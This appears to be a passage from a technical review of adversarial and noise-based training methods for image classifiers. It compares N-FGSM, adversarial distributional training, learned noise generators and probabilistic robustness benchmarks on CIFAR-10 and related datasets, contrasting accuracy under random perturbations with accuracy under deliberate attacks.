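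N-FGSM matches GradAlign with a third of the compute and comes within about three to five points of ten-step PGD training at 8/255 and above. Two-step PGD scores higher than N-FGSM up to 12/255. At 16/255 it becomes unstable, with a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs, so a second gradient step doesn't rule out a collapse.

The size of N-FGSM's perturbations doesn't explain its success, because FGSM without noise still collapsed when de Jorge and colleagues lengthened its step. They had to double N-FGSM's default noise radius to 4ε for a wide residual network at ε = 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and they shortened the default gradient step for the largest ε values on SVHN.

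On ImageNet, N-FGSM has only a small advantage over RS-FGSM. At ε = 6/255, accuracy under PGD was 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for RS-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. Longer training on CIFAR-10 causes a different problem called robust overfitting, in which resistance to attack on the training images no longer generalizes to test images. N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 48.48% at its best epoch and 36.56% at the end of training.

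### What the noise in N-FGSM contributes

De Jorge and colleagues compared uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation for nine combinations of noise strength and step size at ε = 8/255. Each cell lists accuracy under PGD, first for uniform noise and then for Gaussian noise.

| Radius of the uniform noise | Step of 0.75ε | Step of ε | Step of 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 44.1%, 44.2% | 47.9%, 48.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
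| ε | 44.4%, 44.4% | 48.2%, 48.2% | 49.7%, 49.8% |
| 2ε | 44.4%, 44.6% | 48.1%, 48.3% | 49.8%, 49.8% |

The two kinds of noise differ by at most 0.22 points. Both fail in the same cell, where the noise is too weak for the step.

The strength of the noise matters almost as little, provided training doesn't collapse. Increasing the noise radius from 0.5ε to 2ε multiplies the variance by 16 but changes accuracy by less than 0.4 points for the two shorter gradient steps. Lengthening the gradient step from 0.75ε to 1.25ε adds more than five points. The length of the gradient step therefore determines how robust the classifier becomes, as long as the noise keeps training stable.

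The first-order calculation also attributes most of the effect on the loss to the gradient step. At the default settings, the noise accounts for 57% of the perturbation's expected squared length, but for a Gaussian-like gradient its typical effect on the loss is only about 1/38 of the gradient step's.

Every cell in the table includes a gradient step, so the shape of the noise distribution could still matter when noise is used alone. De Jorge and colleagues trained networks on uniform noise alone, which helped against attacks with a small ε but was not very effective against those with a larger ε. They did not repeat the test with Gaussian noise.

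The table also doesn't include noise with two spikes, like an FGSM histogram. The closest evidence comes from GAT, which adds a penalty term to one-step training and starts from Bernoulli noise, which takes one of two values at random. With this start, GAT had 50.98% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 14.93% at 12/255. The same penalty with N-FGSM's noise and no clipping gave 51.80% and 38.71%. Starting from noise with an attack-like histogram brought no visible benefit, although the two versions also differ in clipping and noise strength.

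### Adversarial distributional training

N-FGSM uses the same noise distribution for every image. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, instead fit a separate distribution p to each image, chosen to make the expected loss high:

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_p { E_{δ∼p} L(θ, x + δ, y) + λH(p) } ]

p ranges over distributions inside the epsilon ball. The entropy H(p) = −E[log p(δ)] measures how spread out p is, and λ ≥ 0 is its weight. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its probability on the most harmful perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training.

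If p could take any form, the solution of the inner problem would be

p(δ) ∝ exp( L(θ, x + δ, y) / λ )

inside the ball. As λ grows, this approaches uniform noise, and as λ shrinks to zero, it concentrates on the worst perturbations. The parameter λ therefore moves the method continuously between the average and the worst case.

In practice, p has to come from a family that a computer can fit. Dong and colleagues tried three:

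- The explicit version sets δ = ε tanh(u), where every entry of u has its own normal distribution with a fitted mean and standard deviation. The tanh function keeps each change between −ε and ε. A CIFAR-10 image needs 6,144 such parameters.
- The amortised version trains a second network that looks at the image and outputs those means and standard deviations, which avoids fitting them from scratch for every image.
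- The implicit version gives the second network a random vector as well as the image and uses its output directly as δ. This allows dependence between pixels, but the entropy has no exact formula, so training uses a lower bound on it.

The explicit version sets u = μ + σr, with r drawn from a standard normal distribution, so the gradient of the loss passes through the random draw to μ and σ. Fitting takes seven steps with five draws each, which makes training about five times as slow as PGD training with seven steps.

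The value of λ needs care because the paper's formula and its graph of entropies use different scales. The formula sums the entropy over all pixel values, and at ε = 8/255 that sum can't exceed about −8,500. The graph's axis runs from −30 to 0, so the graph must show averages per pixel value. If training used the sum with the stated λ of 0.01, halving the spread of every pixel change would lower the weighted entropy term by 21. That is more than a realistic gain in loss, so p would remain close to uniform noise.

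In measurements, the explicit distribution behaved very differently from uniform noise. Against a PGD-trained network, it reduced accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20 steps of PGD. Its draws also varied more than PGD's. On an ordinary network, two draws for the same image were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.56 for two PGD restarts. At ε = 8/255, two draws of uniform noise would be 1.42 apart. If every value in the perturbations were ±ε, the first two distances would mean that two draws from the fitted distribution differ in 31% of their signs, and two PGD restarts in 20%.

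The next table compares the three versions to PGD training for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every white-box attack in the comparison.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 49.40% | 48.26% |
| Explicit distribution | 86.89% | 51.69% | 50.56% |
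| Amortised | 87.82% | 51.26% | 50.04% |
| Implicit | 88.00% | 51.23% | 49.81% |

The explicit distribution also improved accuracy under all attacks from 24.49% to 27.13% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.38% to 75.55% on SVHN at ε = 4/255. Every network was more accurate under an attack that estimates gradients from queries than under the white-box attacks, so this comparison shows no sign of gradient masking.

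Both methods in this comparison use current gradients, so gradients alone can't explain the difference of about two points. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the variety of the perturbations. They trained the amortised version with five values of λ from 0 to 1 and found that robustness generally rose with λ, up to a point. This is the most direct evidence that spreading the distribution helps, because setting λ to 0 keeps the gradients but removes the incentive to spread.

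The explicit version's extra computation may also contribute to its gain, though the amortised version keeps most of that gain with only one draw per step. Better settings for ordinary adversarial training improved accuracy more than the distribution did. When Dong and colleagues adopted a stronger recipe for PGD training, with early stopping and better-chosen weight decay, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 54.20% for PGD training and 55.01% for the explicit distribution. This reduced the explicit version's gain from 2.3 points to 0.8, and the implicit version's gain was only 0.2 points.

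### Noise that a generator learns to make useful

Instead of imitating attacks, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, train a generator to produce noise that is useful for training. Their method, MNG-AC, aims to resist ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together. For each batch it picks one of the three attacks at random, computes perturbations against the current classifier, and then

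- passes each image and a random vector through the generator, and projects the resulting noise onto the epsilon ball
- makes a temporary copy of the classifier and updates it on the noisy images
- measures the loss of this copy on the attacked images, and adjusts the generator to lower that loss
- updates the real classifier on the attacked images, with a penalty if it gives different predictions for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of an image.

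The generator therefore learns which noise would have left the classifier more robust after one update. Its output need not resemble any attack.

Removing one part at a time shows how much the generator adds. The table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack of all three kinds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen attacks | 35.0% | 26.2% |
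| With Gaussian noise and the consistency penalty | 40.6% | 31.1% |
| With learned noise and the consistency penalty | 41.4% | 34.2% |

Replacing Gaussian noise with learned noise added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, about one standard deviation over three runs, and 3.1 points on SVHN. Adding the consistency penalty and simple noise (first row to second) gave a larger gain on both datasets.

In the ℓ∞ batches, the Gaussian noise in the second row may have had almost the same histogram as FGSM perturbations. Madaan and colleagues draw the noise with a standard deviation of 1, while ε is 8/255 on the same scale. If they then projected it onto the ℓ∞ box, as they did the generator's output, 97.5% of its values became exactly ε or −ε. In that case, the generator's small advantage on CIFAR-10 is over noise made almost entirely of ±ε values with random signs.

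Madaan and colleagues also used the same CIFAR-10 architecture to test the noise training of Rusak and colleagues, which uses learned noise without attacks. Its noise generator does not take the image as input. Accuracy was 94.6% on clean images but 0.0% under each of the three kinds of attack, whereas MNG-AC had 41.4% under ℓ∞ attacks. The two methods differ in several ways, but this comparison and the table together suggest that MNG-AC gets most of its robustness from the attacks on the current classifier.

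In MNG-AC's own comparison on CIFAR-10, MSD, which combines the three attacks into one, classified more images correctly under every attack than MNG-AC did, with 42.7%. MNG-AC had higher average accuracy across the three kinds of attack, with 57.2% against 53.6%, and took half the training time.

### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim at probabilistic robustness, the probability of a correct answer under random perturbations, instead of worst-case accuracy. They describe attacks with two distributions over images x′ near an original x:

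p_dis(x′) ∝ exp(−c₁‖x′ − x‖₂²)  and  p_vic(x′) ∝ exp(c₂L(θ, x′, y))

The distance distribution p_dis is a Gaussian with higher density for images close to x, and the victim distribution p_vic has higher density for images with a high loss. Their normalised product is the adversarial distribution p_adv. It has the same exponential form as the ideal solution in adversarial distributional training, but with a Gaussian instead of the epsilon ball's hard limit.

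Their main theorem gives a lower bound on probabilistic robustness (PR) under p_dis:

PR ≥ 1 − [ log Z − H(p_dis) − KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic) ] / γ

Z is the normalising constant of p_vic, and γ is the smallest value of c₂L over all misclassified images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The bound suggests training that pushes the two distributions apart.

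However, the expression in square brackets equals c₂ times the average loss under p_dis, as the proof shows. A misclassified image gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The theorem therefore implies

PR ≥ 1 − (average loss under p_dis) / 0.69

which is Markov's inequality. An average loss of 0.07 guarantees a probabilistic robustness of about 90%, and an average above 0.69 guarantees nothing. The way to raise this bound is to lower the average loss under Gaussian noise, and that is exactly what augmented training does.

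Zhang and colleagues pursue the same objective by drawing perturbed images from p_adv and weighting each by exp(−c₂L). The weights give high-loss images less influence, which cancels p_adv's bias toward them. They also prove that, as the number of draws per image grows, the weighted update converges to the update for unweighted draws from p_dis. With exact weights, the method is an indirect form of noise augmentation.

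Unlike the theory, the implemented version draws one perturbation per image. It also replaces c₂ in the weights with a scaling factor β = 0.001, because the original weights would make the training ignore hard images. An image with a loss of 10 then gets a weight only 1% lower than an image with a loss of 0, so the method is almost the same as unweighted training on draws from p_adv.

Those draws are also less random than the name suggests. The sampler uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates small random moves with gradient steps. It runs for 100 steps of size 0.3, with c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.42. At this step size, sampling from p_adv requires random moves with a standard deviation of about √(2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77, but the published setting is 0.001. The process therefore behaves like a gradient attack with a penalty on squared length. Apart from clipping to valid pixel values, the perturbation settles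 at about 0.7 times the loss gradient. If the loss is nearly linear there, the remaining randomness is about a third of 1/255 per pixel value.

The same settings weaken the link to the theorem. With c₁ = 0.3, the Gaussian in p_dis has a standard deviation of 1.29 before it is cut off at the valid range. This standard deviation is larger than the whole range from black to white, so the bound applies to images that are mostly noise, while the experiments measure probabilistic robustness at perturbation scales of 0.1 to 0.2.

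In those experiments, the method had the highest probabilistic robustness (PR) of the methods compared, on two datasets and two architectures. The table shows results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on CIFAR-100. PR is measured at scale 0.2, and PGD uses 20 steps at ε = 8/255. MART is a variant of adversarial training that emphasizes misclassified images.

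| Training | CIFAR-10, PR | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PR | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 77.03% | 45.80% | 58.99% | 24.04% |
| MART | 78.29% | 51.30% | 66.51% | 24.67% |
| Draws from p_adv, no weights | 79.81% | 32.15% | 63.98% | 16.92% |
| Draws from p_adv, with weights | 80.62% | 32.53% | 67.12% | 17.26% |

Compared with PGD training, the full method gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness on CIFAR-10 but lost 13.3 points under PGD attack. At scale 0.1, the gain was only 0.3 points. The loss under PGD attack is partly because the PGD baseline was trained on perturbations from the same box used in the test.

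Zhang and colleagues credit the weights with part of the gain, up to 3.1 points on CIFAR-100. Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to have this effect, and the paper's tables don't include variation between training runs. One result suggests that this variation can be very large. Adding the weights to FGSM training raised accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63% for the wide network on CIFAR-10 but left it at 0.02% or less in the other three settings, probably because only that one run escaped catastrophic overfitting.

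The comparison also omits a network trained on Gaussian noise alone, which the theory makes a necessary baseline. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise improves tolerance of noise more than adversarial training does. It also requires no gradients with respect to the image, whereas Probabilistic Adversarial Training computes 100 per weight update. Without that baseline, the gain over PGD training can't be attributed to the fitted distribution.

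### Results under AutoAttack

In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 classifiers under AutoAttack. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM training gave 44.36%, which is 3.8 points below its accuracy under PGD, and GradAlign gave 44.11%. At ε = 16/255, N-FGSM gave 19.0% and GradAlign 18.4%. FGSM training gave 0.0% at both values of ε.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a slightly lower result for N-FGSM, about 42% on a wide residual network. Both results confirm that training with one gradient from the current classifier per update can produce robustness to a stronger attack, though both are far below what Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured for a recent large network.

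Madaan and colleagues included AutoAttack among their ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks and reported the worst result for each norm, so MNG-AC's 41.4% under ℓ∞ attacks already accounts for AutoAttack. PGD training had 44.9% in the same test, but only 26.2% under ℓ1 attacks, where MNG-AC had 65.4%.

The main results for adversarial distributional training don't include AutoAttack, so its lead of one or two points over PGD training still needs to be checked against that attack. Zhang and colleagues tested Probabilistic Adversarial Training with 20 steps of PGD and with a Carlini–Wagner attack, which left the 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with 30.51% accuracy. A similar network trained with N-FGSM had 44.36% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its training used one image gradient per update instead of 100.

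## Two measures of robustness and how training methods score on them

Networks trained with Zhang and colleagues' Probabilistic Adversarial Training classify randomly perturbed images more accurately than PGD-trained networks do, but are less accurate under attack. Both results can hold for the same network because, in high dimensions, accuracy under random perturbations can differ greatly from accuracy under attack.

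### Definitions

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier predicts for image x, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For M test images,

robust accuracy = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ ]

where δᵢ is the perturbation that a stated attack finds for image i inside the epsilon ball.

Probabilistic robustness (PR) replaces the attack with random draws. For a single image,

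PR(x) = P_{δ∼q}[ f(x + δ) = y ]

where q is a stated distribution. Researchers estimate it by drawing perturbations and counting correct answers, then average over test images. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, also report the share of images whose PR is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is the tolerated error rate. They call this quantile accuracy, or ProbAcc(ρ).

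If a classifier answers correctly for every perturbation in the ball, its PR is 1 for every q on that ball. However, a classifier can have a PR of 1 for one particular q and still answer incorrectly for many perturbations in the ball.

### 99.9% under noise, 0% under attack

A two-class classifier could multiply each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image by +1 or −1, add the results and a constant, and choose the class by the sign of the total. In this example, the total favours the correct class by 99ε.

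Uniform noise from the box changes the lead by a random amount with standard deviation ε√(3072/3) = 32ε. The answer changes only if the noise lowers the lead by more than 99ε, or 3.09 standard deviations, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. FGSM moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the lead, which lowers it by 3,072ε in total, 31 times the drop needed to change the answer. At ε = 8/255, moving each pixel value in the same direction by about a quarter of 1/255 would be enough to change the answer.

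If every test image had this lead, the classifier would have a probabilistic robustness of 99.9% and a robust accuracy of 0%. A stricter tolerance hardly helps, because even an error rate of one in a million requires a lead of only 152ε, a twentieth of what FGSM can remove.

### Why the test distribution matters

A PR figure is hard to interpret unless q is stated. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly without noise. It stayed correct on 97.6% of noise draws from a box of radius 8/255, but on only 47.1% at a radius of 0.12 and 30.6% with Gaussian noise at the same nominal radius of 0.12.

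The distribution can also depend on the classifier. If q always returns the perturbation that PGD finds, PR equals robust accuracy under PGD. Dong and colleagues came close to this by fitting a distribution to each image. Draws from these distributions lowered accuracy about as much as 20 steps of PGD did.

A network trained on the test distribution has an advantage because augmented training lowers the average loss under q, and the test counts errors under the same q on new images. The advantage can disappear when q changes. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the network trained on uniform noise of radius 8/255 stayed correct on 99.1% of draws at that radius but on only 70.5% at radius 0.12, compared with 94.9% for the PGD-trained network at 0.12.

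Training on stronger noise can matter more than matching the test noise's distribution. Under uniform test noise of radius 0.08, the network trained on Gaussian noise stayed correct on 96.2% of draws, and the one trained on uniform noise on 90.9%. The Gaussian noise probably helped more because it had higher variance. The results fit Gaussian noise whose standard deviation equals the nominal radius, clipped at that radius, which has about 1.5 times the variance of uniform noise of the same radius. At a nominal radius of 0.08, such noise would be as strong as uniform noise of radius 0.1, and the ordinary network scored almost the same on the two (61.9% and 61.7%).

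### Probabilistically robust learning

Robey and colleagues want a training objective between the average and the worst case. For each image they consider the smallest number u that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ:

minimise over θ:  E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ u_ρ(x, y) ],  where P_{δ∼q}[ L(θ, x + δ, y) > u_ρ ] ≤ ρ

With a tolerance of ρ = 1%, u is the 99th percentile of the loss under noise. Suppose the loss is 5 on 1% of the box and 0.01 elsewhere. Then u is 0.01 at ρ = 2% and 5 at ρ = 0.5%, so ρ determines whether training ignores the peak or concentrates on it. At ρ = 0, the objective is the worst-case loss, excluding perturbations with probability zero. At ρ = ½, it is the median loss. Robey and colleagues equate this with the average loss when the noise is symmetric, but symmetric noise does not guarantee a symmetric loss distribution.

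Percentiles are hard to minimise, so the algorithm uses an upper bound called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the draws, and it can be written as

min over α of  α + E[ max(L − α, 0) ] / ρ

For each image, the algorithm draws several perturbations from the uniform distribution and adjusts the threshold α until roughly a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it. It then updates the weights using only the perturbations whose losses exceed α.

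The draws are still uniform noise. Zhang and colleagues give the original setting as 20 draws per image. The most harmful of 20 draws should be about 1.9 standard deviations more harmful than the average draw. For a Gaussian-like gradient, its effect is only about 2% of FGSM's, so selecting it brings training hardly any closer to an attack.

The CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues agree with this. The noise and the attack both use ε = 8/255, and the last column counts all test images. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

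| Training | Clean | PGD attack | Correct on at least 99% of noise draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| DALE | 84.83% | 50.02% | 82.90% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The method keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and has the best quantile accuracy, but it has no resistance to PGD. It leads the next best method by 5.7 points in the last column, slightly less than the "more than six" that Robey and colleagues state. The lead is 1.8 points on SVHN and 0.2 on MNIST.

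They also argue theoretically that probabilistic robustness avoids the usual loss of accuracy. In their model, each class is a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the perturbations are uniform in an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For any fixed ρ above zero, the accuracy lost by tolerating errors on a share ρ of the ball shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the loss from guarding against the whole ball does not shrink as d grows.

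Their formulas also show that accuracy falls so little because the robustness requirement is very weak. The best linear classifier for tolerance ρ is also the best against an attacker confined to a smaller ball. The smaller ball's radius is the distance from the centre of the original ball to a plane that cuts off a share ρ of its volume. For d = 3,072 and ρ = 1%, that is about 0.042ε. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 0.50, tolerating 1% of errors is equivalent to resisting attacks of length 0.021.

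### What PRBench compared

Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods, using ten architectures and images from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10, Tiny ImageNet and a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The methods fall into four groups:

- ordinary training
- six kinds of adversarial training, including PGD and KL-PGD, whose attack seeks the largest change in the predicted probabilities
- training on random draws, either plain noise (uniform, Gaussian or Laplace) or the CVaR method
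- AT-PR, which runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example that it estimates to lie in the largest region of misclassified points.

The PR measurements used 100 draws per image at four radii, which is too few to estimate small error rates precisely. An image with a true error rate of 2% would still pass a 99% threshold about 40% of the time.

The next table covers the 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack uses ε = 8/255, and the test noise is uniform. The benchmark's PR figures include only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The "all images" columns show those figures multiplied by clean accuracy, which leaves out the few images that the network classifies correctly only with noise.

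| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 8/255, correct images | Noise 8/255, all images | Noise 0.12, correct images | Noise 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | – | 99.4% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 88.7% | 68.3% | 61.4% |
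| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 87.2% | 94.7% | 82.9% |

Training on uniform noise gives no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, even with a larger network. A pretrained vision transformer with 307 million weights reached 98.0% clean accuracy after noise training but 0.0% under AutoAttack. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a small network trained on uniform noise had 1.75% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, while Chernyak and colleagues reported more than 99% after training on ten fixed draws per image.

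The results for random noise depend on whether misclassified images are counted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually outperforms training on random draws in both measures, and that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with robust accuracy. Adversarial training does come first among correctly classified images. Over all images, however, uniform-noise training is almost ten points ahead of PGD training at 8/255, the training radius. At 0.12, uniform-noise training is 13 points behind PGD training, but Gaussian-noise training ties with PGD training.

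On Tiny ImageNet, with the same architecture, uniform-noise training stays ahead even at 0.12, with about 49% against 46% over all images. On CIFAR-100, it leads at 8/255, with about 73% against 58%, but trails at 0.12, with 30% against 52%.

Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified images out of their count, arguing that a network which keeps giving the same wrong answer is not meaningfully robust. Robey and colleagues' code includes these images, which Zhang and colleagues treat as an inconsistency and correct. However, Robey and colleagues' definition compares each answer with the true label, so a persistently wrong answer already counts as a failure. Leaving these images out favours networks that get the difficult images wrong before any perturbation. Robust accuracy in the benchmark counts all test images, so the two measures have different denominators.

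At least one of the benchmark's calculations appears to include all images, including misclassified ones. For PGD training, the benchmark reports a PR at 8/255 that is 11.4 points higher on training images than on test images. If both figures covered only correctly classified images, PR on the training images would be an impossible 111%.

### The two studies disagree about noise training

Counting all images also makes the benchmark comparable with the earlier results. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network classified correctly on at least 99% of uniform draws at 8/255.

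| Training | Robey and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 79.2% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 88.6% | 83.2% |
| PGD | 82.3% | 82.2% |

Robey and colleagues' results and the benchmark's agree on PGD training but rank plain noise and CVaR in opposite orders. Surprisingly, training on uniform noise in Robey and colleagues' experiments brought no improvement even on uniform noise, so that baseline looks too weak. The benchmark's CVaR network lost four points more clean accuracy than theirs, perhaps because of a different ρ. These results leave it uncertain whether CVaR is better than plain noise.

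The CVaR method is also slow. Zhang and colleagues measured 61 seconds per epoch for CVaR, compared with 30 for ten-step PGD training, 3 for plain noise and 160 for AT-PR. Robey and colleagues, however, describe CVaR as requiring considerably less computation than adversarial training.

Robey and colleagues report that lowering ρ raises accuracy under PGD, as one would expect if the method moved towards the worst case. However, the benchmark's CVaR network had 33.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% under both a Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. This gap suggests gradient masking, so the higher PGD accuracy may not mean that the method moved towards the worst case.

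### The best robust accuracy so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench (2026)* counts 98 CIFAR-10 entries at ε = 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first. The numbers in the name are the network's depth in layers and its width factor. Since the number of weights grows with depth and with the square of width, this network should have nearly ten times as many weights as the WideResNet-28-10 in PRBench, which has 36.5 million. Each gradient computation therefore takes correspondingly more compute.

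Leading networks now have a robust accuracy of roughly 70%, judging by the 71% that Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured for a recent large one. Earlier progress came partly from using larger networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists two WideResNet-70-16 entries, labelled 2020 and 2021, at about 66%. N-FGSM and PGD training reach only 44% and 46%, but on a much smaller 18-layer network. Differences of a point or two between methods on such small networks are weak evidence of how the methods would rank at the top of the leaderboard.

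### Random faults and deliberate attackers

Probabilistic robustness suits systems whose images change by accident, through sensor noise, transmission errors or faulty pixels. These changes aren't selected to cause the worst case, and engineers already set acceptable failure rates for other components. Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events and reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Probabilistic robustness is also easier to measure reliably than worst-case robustness, because gradient masking can't inflate it and its margin of error can be calculated with standard statistics.

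One objection is that real faults seldom follow the distributions in these tests. Independent uniform noise leaves out blur, fog and any noise that neighbouring pixels share, and Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with fog's typical frequencies made a network less accurate on foggy images. Another objection is that a high percentage can still mean frequent errors. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a PR of 99.9% allows about 100 errors an hour. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate for one image is below one in a million takes about 3 million draws without an error.

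The share of perturbations that are harmful hardly matters against a deliberate attacker, who needs only one and can search for it. The search doesn't require access to the model's weights, as Moon and colleagues showed with an attack that only queries the model. A classifier with worst-case robustness is also robust to every distribution on the ball, including ones nobody thought to test.

Robust accuracy overstates safety if the attack is weak. It also covers only one norm and one ε, and a real attacker has no reason to keep to either. For example, the PGD-trained network in Madaan and colleagues' comparison was much less accurate under ℓ1 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks.

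The choice between measures also depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, PGD training scores 10.3 points lower than uniform-noise training on clean images and 46.3 points higher under AutoAttack. If all errors are equally harmful, PGD training gives better results only when more than about 18% of images are attacked. If an error under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.2%.
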